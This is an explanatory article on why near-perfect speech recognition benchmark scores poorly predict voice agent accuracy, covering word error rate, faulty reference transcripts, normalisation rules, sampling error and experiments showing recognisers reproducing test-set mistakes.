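# Why near-perfect scores on speech recognition benchmarks say little about recognition in deployed voice agents

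## How speech recognition is tested and where scores stand

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or speech recognisers, convert recorded or live speech into text. People use them for dictation, captions and meeting notes, and companies increasingly use them in voice agents, which talk with a user and act on what the user says, for instance by looking up an order or booking a visit. Researchers and vendors compare recognisers on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of recordings with agreed transcripts. On the best-known English benchmarks, the leading systems of 2026 get roughly 2 to 5% of words wrong. Yet recognisers with such scores still fail in telephone calls, sometimes badly enough that the caller gives up.

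### Word error rate

Nearly all of these scores are word error rates (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, the text that the benchmark treats as the correct answer, and finds the smallest number of edits that turn one into the other. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. With N words in the reference transcript,

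WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a customer says "cancel my order for nine chairs" and the recogniser returns "cancel order for five chairs please". The output lacks "my" (one deletion), has "five" for "nine" (one substitution) and ends with a "please" that nobody said (one insertion). The reference has six words, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%. WER counts all three errors equally, although only "five" would lead anyone to cancel the wrong order.

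Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%. Each substitution or deletion involves a different word in the reference transcript, so together they can't outnumber the reference words, but insertions have no limit. If a customer says "yes please" and the system transcribes "yes please thank you for watching", the four inserted words and two-word reference give a WER of 200%. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, evaluators usually count characters instead of words and report a character error rate (CER).

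Before counting errors, evaluators apply text normalisation, a set of rules that removes differences in spelling, case, punctuation and number format. Without it, differences in style count as errors. If the reference is "I'll take twenty-five" and the output is "I will take 25", the two substitutions and one insertion give an error rate of 100% on a three-word reference. After normalisation, the two match. Most English benchmarks start from the rules that OpenAI published with its Whisper recogniser, which also delete fillers such as "uh" and "um". Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, from a company that tests AI models independently, adds many more rules, so that "303-775-4498" equals "303 775 4498" and "gmail dot com" equals "gmail.com". Its rules keep symbols that carry meaning, such as the dollar sign in "$50". These rules are judgement calls, and the company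 revised them in both April and May 2026, so scores from before and after those changes are not strictly comparable. People write the reference transcripts, which also contain mistakes, and these matter more as error rates fall.

### The recordings behind the scores

The makers of a dataset normally split it into a large part for training recognisers and a small part for testing them. In a well-made split, no recording appears in both parts, and often no speaker does either. But both parts come from the same source, so a recogniser trained on one and tested on the other hears new voices with familiar microphones, subject matter and ways of talking. This is called an in-distribution test. Four datasets recur throughout the literature.

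LibriSpeech, from 2015, consists of about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Volunteers for the LibriVox project read out-of-copyright books aloud, mostly at home on their own equipment, and aimed to be pleasant to listen to. The dataset's makers ranked the speakers by how many errors an earlier recogniser made on them, then labelled the easier half "clean" and the harder half "other", so "clean" speech was already easy for a machine to recognise. Each label has a test set of a little over five hours.

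FLEURS covers 102 languages. Native speakers read single sentences from Wikipedia into a microphone. The test sets are short, at two to three and a half hours for each of the major European languages.

VoxPopuli consists of recordings from the European Parliament. The speakers are mostly politicians, some of them using a second language. They address the chamber through fixed microphones, often from notes, and one person talks at a time while the others listen.

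Earnings22 holds 119 hours of conference calls in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. The transcription company Rev gathered the calls from firms around the world to obtain a range of English accents. The recordings include technical vocabulary, unscripted answers and people talking over each other, and are the closest of the four to an ordinary telephone call.

The people on an earnings call are still professionals addressing investors, and no one in any of the four datasets is talking to a machine to complete a task.

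### Claims of human parity

An early comparison with people also used LibriSpeech. In December 2015 Dario Amodei and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu published Deep Speech 2, a recogniser that learned directly from audio and text. They paid crowd workers to transcribe the same test clips, had two workers do each clip and kept the better attempt. On the clean part of LibriSpeech, Deep Speech 2 had a WER of 5.33% and the workers 5.83%. On the harder part the workers were slightly ahead, at 12.69% against 13.25%. The paper claimed only that the system was competitive with human workers on several standard datasets, but on speech recorded in noisy public places, the system made nearly twice as many errors as the workers (21.79% against 11.84%).

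In 2016 Microsoft researchers claimed "human parity" in the title of a paper on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. They measured a word error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers and about the same for their own system. A year later IBM had other transcribers do the same test more carefully and measured 5.1%. Whether a system matched human accuracy therefore depended on who the transcribers were, how carefully they worked and which recordings they heard.

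Such comparisons have since attracted less attention. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird observe that public benchmarks increasingly suggest human-level performance, but caution that the scores do not always reflect how the models work in real use. In *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026), the app maker Inscribe tested the free recogniser that Apple builds into its phones and laptops, which runs on the device itself. Its error rates on LibriSpeech were 2.12% on the clean part and 4.56% on the other, well under half those of Baidu's crowd workers.

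### Scores in late 2026

Most comparisons rely on two public rankings. The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, averages WER over eight public English test sets of short clips, including both parts of LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli and five hours of Earnings22. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 86 systems in results dated 27 March 2026. Cohere Labs Transcribe led with 5.42%, and the tenth system scored 6.05%. By 22 May, Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a model from IBM in the lead at 5.33%. The best average WER was 7.32% on English recordings longer than 30 seconds, where hesitations and repairs are more common, and 2.67% on a set of five other European languages in which every recording is read speech.

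Artificial Analysis runs the other ranking. Its index rests on about eight hours of audio. Half of the weight goes to a private test set of 469 clips of the kind of thing people say to voice agents. The company withholds the recordings and transcripts so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. A quarter goes to VoxPopuli and a quarter to six calls from Earnings22, and the company corrected the reference transcripts for both before using them. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported that the leader had an error rate of 2.3% when this version of the index began in February 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) relayed that a model from the Chinese startup StepFun took first place on 22 September with 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its predecessor.

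By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had a different leader, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview, also at 1.7%, and ten systems scored 2.4% or lower. StepFun's model was now listed at 2.5%, up from 1.7%, without an explanation. That 0.8-point change is larger than the gap between first and tenth place.

The two rankings also order models differently. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, Cohere's model has a lower WER than ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, at 5.42% against 5.83%. On the Artificial Analysis index, Scribe v2 is ahead, at 2.2% against 4.6%. The two tests use different recordings, reference transcripts and normalisation rules, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. WER also varies with the company hosting the model. Artificial Analysis measured Whisper Large v3, which has a single set of published weights, at 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1%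 on three providers' services.

A test is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the lowest possible error rate that the remaining differences are a poor measure of ability. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) contrasts "controlled and often saturated settings", meaning scripted speech in American accents, with conversation and other accents. In May the company added eleven private test sets that cover both sides of that contrast, though the leaderboard's default average still leaves them out. It extended this coverage with Egyptian and Nigerian English in November (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*) and with workplace clips full of commands, file paths and phone numbers in December.

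### What a voice agent does with speech

Most voice agents are chains of separate programs, though some newer ones feed the audio straight into a single model that also speaks. In a chain, the audio that reaches the recogniser depends on the steps before it, and every later step depends on the recogniser's transcript.

The chain begins with a voice activity detector, a small program that sorts each slice of incoming audio into speech and everything else. Benchmark clips don't need this step because someone has already chosen them for containing speech. An open telephone line also carries traffic noise, television, other people in the room and sometimes the agent's own voice from the caller's loudspeaker. If the detector reacts late, the recogniser never receives the first word. If it reacts to the television, the recogniser may accurately transcribe words that nobody addressed to the agent.

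Next the agent has to decide where the caller's turn ends and cut the audio there. Dataset makers cut their clips afterwards, when they have the complete recording. A live system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a silence is the end of a request or only a pause for thought. In one sample clip published by Artificial Analysis, a caller starts an account number with "A A C", apologizes, and corrects it to "A C C". If an agent cut the audio before the correction, it would look up the wrong account. Always waiting longer would delay the response to every caller.

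Transcription then happens live. The recogniser takes in audio in slices, typically 20 milliseconds long in the Artificial Analysis live test, and issues partial transcripts that it may still revise, followed by final ones. It often has to finalise a word before the rest of the sentence arrives, which reduces accuracy because later words can help identify earlier ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had a word error rate of 2.6% on whole files, while its live counterpart had 4.0% and delivered text 0.40 seconds after the end of speech, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER...* (2026). The gap between live and whole-file transcription is narrowing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) gives 2.5% at 0.13 seconds for the live leader in October, against 2.0% for Microsoft's whole-file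 model.

Both kinds of score come from the same test sets, however, so the live scores mostly reflect the effect of time pressure and leave out the effect of the phone connection. A traditional telephone connection drops all sound above about 3,400 hertz, including much of what distinguishes "s" from "f", while LibriSpeech files keep frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Mobile and internet calls add compression and gaps.

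The transcript goes to a language model, which works out what the caller wants and can correct some recognition errors in the process. A capable model will almost certainly read "cancer" in "I want to cancer my order" as "cancel". Errors in a surname or the fourth digit of a postcode are much harder to correct, because the wrong version looks as plausible as the right one and the model usually receives plain text that doesn't mark which words the recogniser had low confidence in. Uncorrected errors carry over into the model's reasoning and the agent's spoken reply. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave this compounding as a reason for measuring live accuracy.

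Finally, the agent queries a database, moves an appointment or sends an email. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) point out in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that the software behind the agent needs exact email addresses, account identifiers, dates and dollar amounts. One wrong word in a twenty-word request is a WER of 5%, about the level of the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but the request fails completely if that word is part of the order number.

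Callers also change how they speak when the agent misunderstands them. They repeat themselves, slow down, raise their voices or start spelling, so an error in one transcript affects the audio the recogniser receives next. A benchmark recording stays the same whatever the recogniser outputs.

### The question

Deployment shift is the general term for such differences between the test recordings and the speech a system receives in use, whether in the speakers, the sound, the content or the style. A shift does not always reduce accuracy. A recogniser trained on a wide enough range of recordings may handle a new accent or a poor phone line well, while one trained mainly on audiobooks may not. OpenAI's 2022 study of Whisper found that systems with nearly equal LibriSpeech scores could differ greatly in accuracy on other recordings.

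A company about to use a speech recogniser on its phone line needs to know whether a system that scores 1.7% really transcribes better than one that scores 2.4%, or whether the difference comes from the test. It also needs to know how well either score predicts the share of callers whose names, numbers and requests will be transcribed correctly.

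## Why error rates stop falling on a fixed test

Mistakes in the reference transcripts limit how far measured error rates can fall. Where the reference is wrong, a correct transcription counts as an error, and these errors stay in the score however good the recogniser becomes.

### The arithmetic of the floor

Suppose that 3% of the words in a reference transcript are wrong. A perfect transcriber disagrees with the reference at those words and nowhere else, and so scores about 3%. An ordinary recogniser adds its own errors. If they fall on other words,

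measured WER ≈ reference error + true error

If 3% of the words in a test's reference transcripts are wrong, a recogniser with a true error of 2% scores 5%. If its developers halve the true error to 1%, users see half as many mistakes, but the score falls only to 4%, an improvement of a fifth. An error rate of 3% in the references is realistic. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) flagged roughly that share of VoxPopuli's reference words as wrong.

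The simple sum fails when the recogniser and the reference are wrong about the same word. Say the speaker said "fifteen" and the reference has "fifty". If the recogniser returns "sixteen", the scoring program counts one error where the sum counts two. If the recogniser also returns "fifty", the program counts none. Let x be the share of words that both get wrong in different ways, and y the share that both get wrong in the same way. Then

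measured WER ≈ reference error + true error − x − 2y

If the errors overlapped only by chance, the overlap would be 3% of 2%, or 0.06%. But a mumbled word or an unfamiliar name is hard for typists and recognisers alike, so the real overlap is probably larger and the simple sum is a little too high. The y term can distort the score more. A recogniser that reproduced every mistake in the reference and made no others would score 0% despite a true error rate of 3%, while a perfect transcriber would score 3%. A score below the floor is therefore possible, and it suggests that the recogniser is reproducing mistakes in the reference.

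One way to estimate the floor is to have two people transcribe the same audio. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that two people's transcripts of 100 clips of American radio differed by 2.57%. The recogniser differed from the human reference by 5.14% on a sample of 600 clips. The 2.57% includes both people's mistakes. If they were equally careful and erred on different words, each was wrong about 1.3% of the time, and that would be the floor for a recogniser scored against either transcript.

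Human transcripts can also differ far more than this even when the transcribers mishear little. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024), four human transcripts of the same recordings of African American English differed from one another by 10 to 20%. The two most similar came from the same transcription company, whose typists followed the same style guide. The floor therefore depends on what transcribers were told to write down as well as on how well they listened.

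### The cleaning of VoxPopuli and Earnings22

In February 2026 Artificial Analysis corrected the reference transcripts for two of the public datasets in its index and published scores from before and after. According to its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), staff reviewed the transcripts by hand. They fixed misspelt and misheard words and restored words that the original transcribers had left out, including genuine repetitions such as "the the". They removed fragments such as the "evac-" before "evacuate", which have no settled spelling, and kept speakers' clear grammatical mistakes.

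One 16-word VoxPopuli reference began "Mr President, I have another complaint", omitting the speaker's opening "Thank you". A flawless transcript therefore had two extra words and a WER of 12.5%. Another reference had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries".

After the cleaning, WER fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. The largest falls on VoxPopuli were for Rev AI (5.4 points), Deepgram's Nova-3 (5.2) and OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 (5.1). The largest on Earnings22 were for Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR Flash (7.7), NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 (7.4) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.9). The only result that got worse was Google's Chirp 2 on VoxPopuli, where its WER rose by 1.4 points.

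For good systems, falls of this size mean that most of the errors in the old score came from the test. Without any change to the models, Mistral's Voxtral Small fell 4.6 points to 1.8% on the cleaned VoxPopuli, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 4.4% on the cleaned Earnings22. Adding back the falls gives earlier scores of about 6.4% for Voxtral Small and 11.3% for Gemini.

Wrong references can change the ranking of systems as well as hide progress, because they don't affect every score equally. On VoxPopuli, the changes in error rate after the references were corrected range from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 1.4, a spread several times wider than the gaps between leading systems. Chirp 2's output must have matched the old references in places where they departed from the audio. The model may tidy speech much as parliamentary transcribers do, or it may have learned their habits from similar recordings,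 but the scores alone don't show which.

The same errors probably inflate the error rates on the Open ASR Leaderboard, where VoxPopuli and Earnings22 are two of eight test sets. If its reference transcripts for those two sets are as faulty as the ones Artificial Analysis corrected, they add about (3.5 + 5.6) / 8, or 1.1 points, to the average error rate. That is more than the 0.63 points between the first and tenth systems in the March 2026 results.

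The cleaned transcripts also limit how far measured error rates can fall. Artificial Analysis describes them as a best effort and invites corrections, and because they include every repetition, they favour recognisers that also write repetitions down. The company dropped a third dataset, AMI, which consists of recorded meetings, from its index because the errors were so extensive that correcting them would have required many judgement calls. Srivastav and colleagues list AMI among the Open ASR Leaderboard's eight datasets.

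### Spelling, numbers and fillers

Even when the reference transcript has no mistakes, correct output is counted as wrong if it follows different conventions and normalisation misses the difference. Artificial Analysis's normalisation rules cover many such pairs, including "7:00pm" and "7pm", "totalled" and "totaled", and "mg/dL" and "milligrams per deciliter".

Normalisation rules can also introduce errors. A rule that merges neighbouring number words could turn a repeated "twelve million twelve million" into 24,000,000, and the company's rules now keep the two numbers separate. They also accept "Matteo" for "Mateo" in its recordings, because the spelling can't be determined from the audio. That is a fair way to score the recogniser, but an agent searching for a customer under the wrong spelling may still not find the right record.

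Switchboard, the set of telephone conversations behind the human parity claims of 2016, shows how much reference transcripts and scoring rules can affect error rates. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct the references and then rescored the output of six recognisers. The word error rate of the best one, a research system from IBM, fell from 4.39% to 2.72% with the corrected references and to 2.30% after further changes to the scoring. Most of the corrections reversed a preparation script that had split every contraction in two, so that a single mistake on "I'm" could count as two errors.

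Under the original scoring, Amazon's commercial service had an error rate of 8.25% and Microsoft's had 8.62%. The lead changed hands three times as the researchers altered one scoring rule after another, and Microsoft finished ahead with 4.50% to Amazon's 5.01%. The last change of lead came when they stopped penalising systems for leaving out backchannels, the "uh-huh" sounds of a listener. Google's service never transcribes these, and the same rule change lowered its error rate from 8.41% to 7.55%. Whether a missing "uh-huh" is an error depends on the purpose of the transcript, and it is unlikely to matter to a customer changing a delivery address.

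Even on LibriSpeech, the error rate reported for a model can vary by a few tenths of a point. Inscribe ran three sizes of Whisper on the clean test set and got error rates 0.28 to 0.42 points higher than OpenAI had published. It attributed the difference to slightly stricter normalisation and to compression of the models, without separating the two. *Quantizing Whisper* (Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal, 2025) reports 3.48% for the uncompressed Whisper Small on that set, close to OpenAI's 3.4%. On the harder LibriSpeech set, however, it reports 11.88%, against OpenAI's 7.6% and Inscribe's 7.95%. The model and the recordings were the same, so the gap of about four points must come from the software around the model or from the scoring.

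The biggest choice in writing a reference transcript is whether to record what the speaker said or what the speaker meant. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, made both versions for 106 dictated messages, all read aloud by one person. The script, which served as the intended version, differed from what the reader said in 453 of 10,776 words, so a perfect verbatim transcript would have an error rate of about 4.2% against it. On the messages recorded in a quiet room, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe's error rate against the script fell from 6.9% to 3.9% with a setting that removes fillers and false starts. The rate for ElevenLabs' live model fell from 12.8% to 5.1% with a similar setting. Matching the script more closely helps someone dictating an email, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models recognized the sounds better.

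### Sampling error

A test set is also a sample, and another sample of the same kind of speech would give a somewhat different score. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) observed in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that small gains had become hard to interpret once many systems had error rates in the low single digits. They knew of little work on how large a speech test set must be for a change in score to be statistically significant.

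LibriSpeech's clean test set has 2,620 utterances, mostly about a sentence long, from 20 women and 20 men who each read for about eight minutes. The reference transcripts contain 52,576 words, according to a results table on the code-hosting site GitCode. A gap of 0.1 percentage points between two systems' error rates is therefore about 53 errors, or little more than one per speaker. Speakers average about 1,300 words each, so if a system's error rate on just one of them rises from 2% to 6%, that adds about 53 errors and raises its overall error rate by 0.1 points.

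The usual way to calculate a confidence interval treats the 2,620 utterances as independent pieces of evidence. They are not, because a strong accent or a poor microphone affects everything a speaker reads. After ten bad clips from one reader, an eleventh bad clip is hardly news. If each speaker contributes m utterances and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the correct interval is wider than the naive one by a factor of about

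√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 65 utterances per speaker, a correlation of only 0.05 doubles the width.

The remedy is to resample whole speakers, a method called the blockwise bootstrap. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, introduced it to speech recognition. To compare systems A and B on the clean LibriSpeech set, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

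1. For each of the 40 speakers, count the reference words, A's errors and B's errors.
2. Draw 40 speakers at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some speakers will appear two or three times and others not at all.
3. Add up the counts for the drawn speakers, subtract A's errors from B's, and divide by the number of words. The result is the WER gap that this imaginary test set would have shown.
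4. Repeat the draw several thousand times.
5. Sort the gaps and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the choice of speakers is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Liu and Peng tested the method on simulated errors, where they knew the true gap. With blocks of 30 utterances and a correlation of 0.2, the ordinary 95% interval contained that gap only 54% of the time, compared with 95% for the blockwise interval.

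*Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) applied both resampling methods to LibriSpeech. One recogniser had a word error rate of 3.77% on the clean set. Resampling utterances gave an interval of 3.54–4.00%, and resampling speakers gave 3.33–4.23%, almost twice as wide. On the harder set, resampling speakers instead of utterances widened the interval from 9.66–10.53% to 8.40–12.20%.

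Intervals for the gap between two systems are often narrower than these, because both systems transcribe the same speakers and a difficult voice raises both error rates. A second recogniser had an error rate of 3.25% on the clean set, 0.52 points lower than the first. Resampling with speakers as blocks gave an interval of 0.32 to 0.71 points for that gap, slightly wider than the 0.35 to 0.67 from resampling utterances. Two systems can therefore have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably. Testing both systems on the same speakers doesn't always help this much. On AMI meetings, Liu and Peng found that the interval for the gap between two systems doubled in width when they resampled in blocks.

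Resampling whole speakers may be too cautious if some of a speaker's clips are effectively independent. Liu and Peng therefore tried smaller blocks, grouping each speaker's utterances by similarity of wording, and got an interval of 3.41 to 4.14% for the first recogniser. But this assumes that a person's errors on differently worded sentences are unrelated, which is doubtful when an accent or a microphone causes the errors, so resampling whole speakers seems safer.

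With speakers as blocks, the gap between those two recognisers was uncertain by about 0.2 points either way. This uncertainty is very roughly proportional to the square root of the number of errors, so for two systems near 1.2% it might be about 0.12 points, and a difference of 0.1 would be inconclusive. The difference between 1.7% and 2.4% on the Artificial Analysis index is probably too large to be chance, since that index uses more audio than the clean LibriSpeech set. However, six earnings calls make up a quarter of the index's weight, and six are too few to estimate reliably how much the score would change with different calls.

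Ranking many systems also makes chance differences likely. A list of ten contains 45 pairs, so if all ten systems were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% level. Mansoor and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when they tested eleven dictation systems, two of them under an additional setting. The first-placed entry was clearly better than the second on messages read in a quiet room, but not on whispered messages or those read with a fan running. Their confidence intervals cover only variation between messages, since one person read them all.

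Resampling can't add speakers the test never included. The clean LibriSpeech test set draws on the easier half of the readers. The harder set, as Söhler and colleagues note, draws only on the third quarter by difficulty, so neither set includes the most difficult quarter. Resampling also can't remove the floor on the error rate, because every redrawn test set contains the same faulty reference transcripts. A larger test would narrow the confidence interval but not lower the floor.

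### Progress that the floor does not explain away

Low scores are still useful evidence of progress. The floor set by faulty references can slow the fall in error rates but can't cause it, because the same references count against old and new systems alike. On the clean LibriSpeech set, Deep Speech 2 scored 5.33% in 2015. GitHub's *WER are we?*, a list of published results, includes a system at 1.9% in May 2020, and Aksënova and colleagues cite another from that year at 1.4%. If the references are perfect, the true error rate fell by 74% between Deep Speech 2 and the 1.4% system. If 1% of the reference words are wrong, it fell from 4.33% to 0.4%, or by 91%, and the floor makes the progress look smaller than it was.

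Results on Switchboard are similar. Against the corrected references, IBM's system had a WER of 2.30%, compared with 4.33% for the better of two professional transcription services that labelled the speakers. The comparison somewhat favours IBM's system, which, as Faria and colleagues note, received the calls already cut into utterances and had most of the speakers in its training data. But correcting the references lowered the system's WER further, so bad references clearly did not cause its low score.

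Large gaps on an old test also remain informative. When Inscribe ran five recognisers on the clean LibriSpeech set, their error rates ranged from 2.12% for Apple's current recogniser to 9.02% for its predecessor. That gap is more than 3,600 word errors, far more than faulty references or an unlucky choice of speakers could plausibly produce.

LLM Reference's *LibriSpeech WER*, a page that tracks published scores, listed the leading models at 1.1 to 1.4% in November 2026. The best score has fallen by 0.3 points since 2020, from 1.4% to 1.1%, or about 160 fewer word errors. If the reference transcripts are perfect, true error fell by 21%. If 1% of the reference words are wrong, true error fell from 0.4% to 0.1%, a fourfold improvement. The published scores are consistent with both calculations, which assume that none of the gain came from models reproducing errors in the references. The leading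 figure is also NVIDIA's own, with no record of the scoring software, and differences in normalisation can be as large as the whole gain.

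## Experiments on recognisers that have learned the test

In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues at Hume AI, a company that develops voice models, found that the models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced many of the mistakes in its reference transcripts. They call this benchmark optimisation, meaning gains in a test score that come from features of the test and not from better transcription. A recogniser that worked from the sound alone would seldom make the same mistakes, because many of them sound nothing like what the speaker said. A careful listener would not write "Mr President" for "Thank you, Mr President".

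The study tested 11 publicly downloadable models. Developers rarely publish all their training data, so the researchers could not simply search it for the test recordings. Instead, they checked whether the models reproduced words in the reference transcripts that can't be determined from the audio, because the transcript was wrong, the researchers had silenced the word, or two spellings sounded the same. A model that matches the reference on these words far more often than chance must be using something other than the sound of the word.

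### A panel of models to find wrong references

To count how often models copied mistakes in the reference transcripts, the researchers first had to find those mistakes. Checking every clip by hand is slow, so they used four of the 11 models instead. They chose Kimi-Audio, Qwen3-ASR, Voxtral Mini and Moonshine because their transcripts closely matched the sounds in the recordings. A program aligned each of the four transcripts with the reference, and the researchers counted a reference error wherever all four differed from it in the same way. In the clip that begins "Thank you, Mr President, I have another complaint", all four included the greeting and the reference left it out.

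The panel flagged 1,113 errors in the reference transcripts of 745 VoxPopuli clips, about 40% of the test set. In 586 of these errors the reference had a wrong word, and in the other 527 it left out or added a word. Artificial Analysis had already corrected the references for some of the same clips by hand, and 93% of the errors the panel flagged in those clips also appeared among the human corrections. The corrections the panel missed were mostly formatting changes.

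A panel member would get a copying rate of zero on a list built partly from its own transcripts, since the list contains only places where those transcripts differ from the reference. The researchers therefore scored each member on the errors that the other three all flagged.

Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, had used disagreement between models similarly on 92 Russian recordings. Wherever several recognisers seemed to make a mistake, an annotator rechecked the reference. Some references were misspelt, but others were only one of several acceptable transcripts. Unanimous disagreement with a reference is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with it, but not proof that the speaker said something else. The 93% agreement with human corrections on VoxPopuli suggests that few flagged errors were false alarms.

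### Copying a wrong reference

Six models left out the "Thank you" in the complaint clip. They were Cohere's Transcribe, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, IBM's Granite Speech, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal and Boson AI's Higgs Audio. The other five, including Whisper and the whole panel, transcribed it. Lebryk and colleagues also noticed that models that dropped the greeting wrote "Mr" without a full stop, as VoxPopuli does, while most of the others included the full stop.

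The same six models had the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, at 5.4–5.8%, and they copied 18–30% of the flagged errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more copied at most 10%, and Whisper copied only 2%. Using the human corrections instead of the panel's list hardly changed the order, but it raised the rates to 38–52% for the six and 7–19% for the rest. One likely reason is that the panel's list leaves out any mistake that even one panel member copied, so it over-represents mistakes that are obvious from the audio.

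Each copied mistake lowers a model's WER, which partly explains the link between low WER and copying. Some of the six models may therefore rank highly because they copy, so the link does not show that more accurate recognisers copy more.

Some copied mistakes are hard to explain unless the models have learned the test. In one clip the speaker says "more than one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference has "more than 1 amendments". Four models wrote "1" or "one". The two versions sound quite different, and a model guessing from ordinary English would be unlikely to produce "more than one amendments", which is ungrammatical.

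### Restoring silenced numbers

For the second test, the researchers removed a number from the audio and looked for it in the transcript. They used an alignment program to locate the number, then silenced it and the 120 milliseconds on either side. They did the same to any other mention of the number in the clip. They excluded numbers that the program could not locate reliably, as well as "one", which is easy to guess and to confuse with other uses of the word.

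On LibriSpeech, the top models restored about 40% of the silenced numbers exactly. On VoxPopuli the rates were lower, with Cohere's model highest at 27%.

Some of this could be guesswork. Only a few years could plausibly precede "draft budget" in a debate from around 2010, and a language model may have memorised the text of an old novel. To check, the researchers measured how probable each VoxPopuli number was when a model received a completely silent recording. When they counted only the 62 of 92 numbers that were hardest to guess this way, Cohere's rate rose from 27% to 36%, Canary-Qwen's from 14% to 24% and Granite's from 10% to 19%. If the models had been guessing from the wording, their rates should have fallen.

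The researchers also calculated how much the rest of the recording helped. For a silenced number r,

audio lift = [log p(r | clip with r silenced) − log p(r | entirely silent clip)] / characters in r

Both probabilities take the surrounding transcript into account. A positive lift means the remaining audio made the missing number more probable. For Cohere's model, the average lift was 1.52 per character on real VoxPopuli recordings, which for a four-digit year would multiply the probability by e^(4 × 1.52), or about 440. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, the lift fell to 0.54, a factor of about nine. Since the words were identical, the difference must come from the voice or the recording. Synthetic speech doesn't in itself lower the lift, since Whisper's rose from 0.70 to 1.01 on the generic voice.

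This evidence is narrower than the evidence on copying. The researchers compared real VoxPopuli clips with versions in the cloned voices of speakers recorded after the models' training, and the drop in restored numbers was statistically significant only for Cohere's model and Canary-Qwen. Whisper, which copies very little, still restored about 8% of numbers on one set of VoxPopuli clips and 6% on new parliamentary recordings, so a rate of that size is probably ordinary guessing.

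### Matching each test's spelling

Test sets differ in how they transcribe speech. *Preference-ASR* (2026) points out that LibriSpeech spells out numbers in lower case, SPGISpeech (a set of financial calls) uses digits, and Earnings22 mixes the two. A model that can identify a clip's test set from its sound could transcribe the clip in that set's style.

The third test measures whether a model changes its spelling to match the dataset. VoxPopuli transcripts always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts always use "Mister". A model's switch rate is the lower of its rates of matching the reference on the two datasets. A model that always writes "Mr" matches every VoxPopuli clip and no LibriSpeech clip, so its switch rate is 0%. One that picks at random can't be expected to exceed 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%.

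A second pair of spellings, "any one" and "anyone", varies by book within LibriSpeech. For "we should not shoot any one", six models used the two-word form, as the reference does. For a sentence about the word "camouflage", where the reference has "anyone", nine used the single word. Eight models had a switch rate above 50% on this pair. But a model could choose the right spelling from the wording of the sentence, without recognising the recording, because old-fashioned prose is more likely to contain "any one". The "Mr" and "Mister" pair has a similar weakness, since parliamentary speeches and novels also differ in wording.

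Because of normalisation, switching between spellings may do little for a model's WER. It matters more as a sign that the model can tell datasets apart. Other transcription conventions affect WER more. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) compared two valid transcripts of the same audio, one with every filler, repetition and false start and one without. Both contained the same content words, but the WER between them was 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a set of recorded talks, and 12.1% on AMI meetings. Both datasets are on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Normalisation shrinks these gaps by deleting the fillers, but a model that matched each test's transcription style could still lower its WER without recognising any more words.

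*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) applied an earlier version of these tests to 11 models from the leaderboard. Most showed signs of benchmark optimisation on at least one test, but the sets of models that did so on each test only partly overlapped, so a model that passes one test may still fail another.

### What copying is worth

Copying mistakes from the reference transcripts lowers a model's WER by roughly the copying rate times the share of reference words that are wrong. In VoxPopuli, where 3% of reference words are wrong, copying 18% of the mistakes lowers WER by about 0.5 points (0.18 × 3), and copying 30% lowers it by 0.9 points. For the five models that copy little, the reduction is between 0.1 and 0.3 points.

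This estimate is not from Lebryk and colleagues. It assumes that each flagged error involves the same number of words, and it uses the panel's list, on which copying rates are lower than on the human corrections. If the human-based rates applied to the same 3% of words, the six models would gain 1.1 to 1.6 points.

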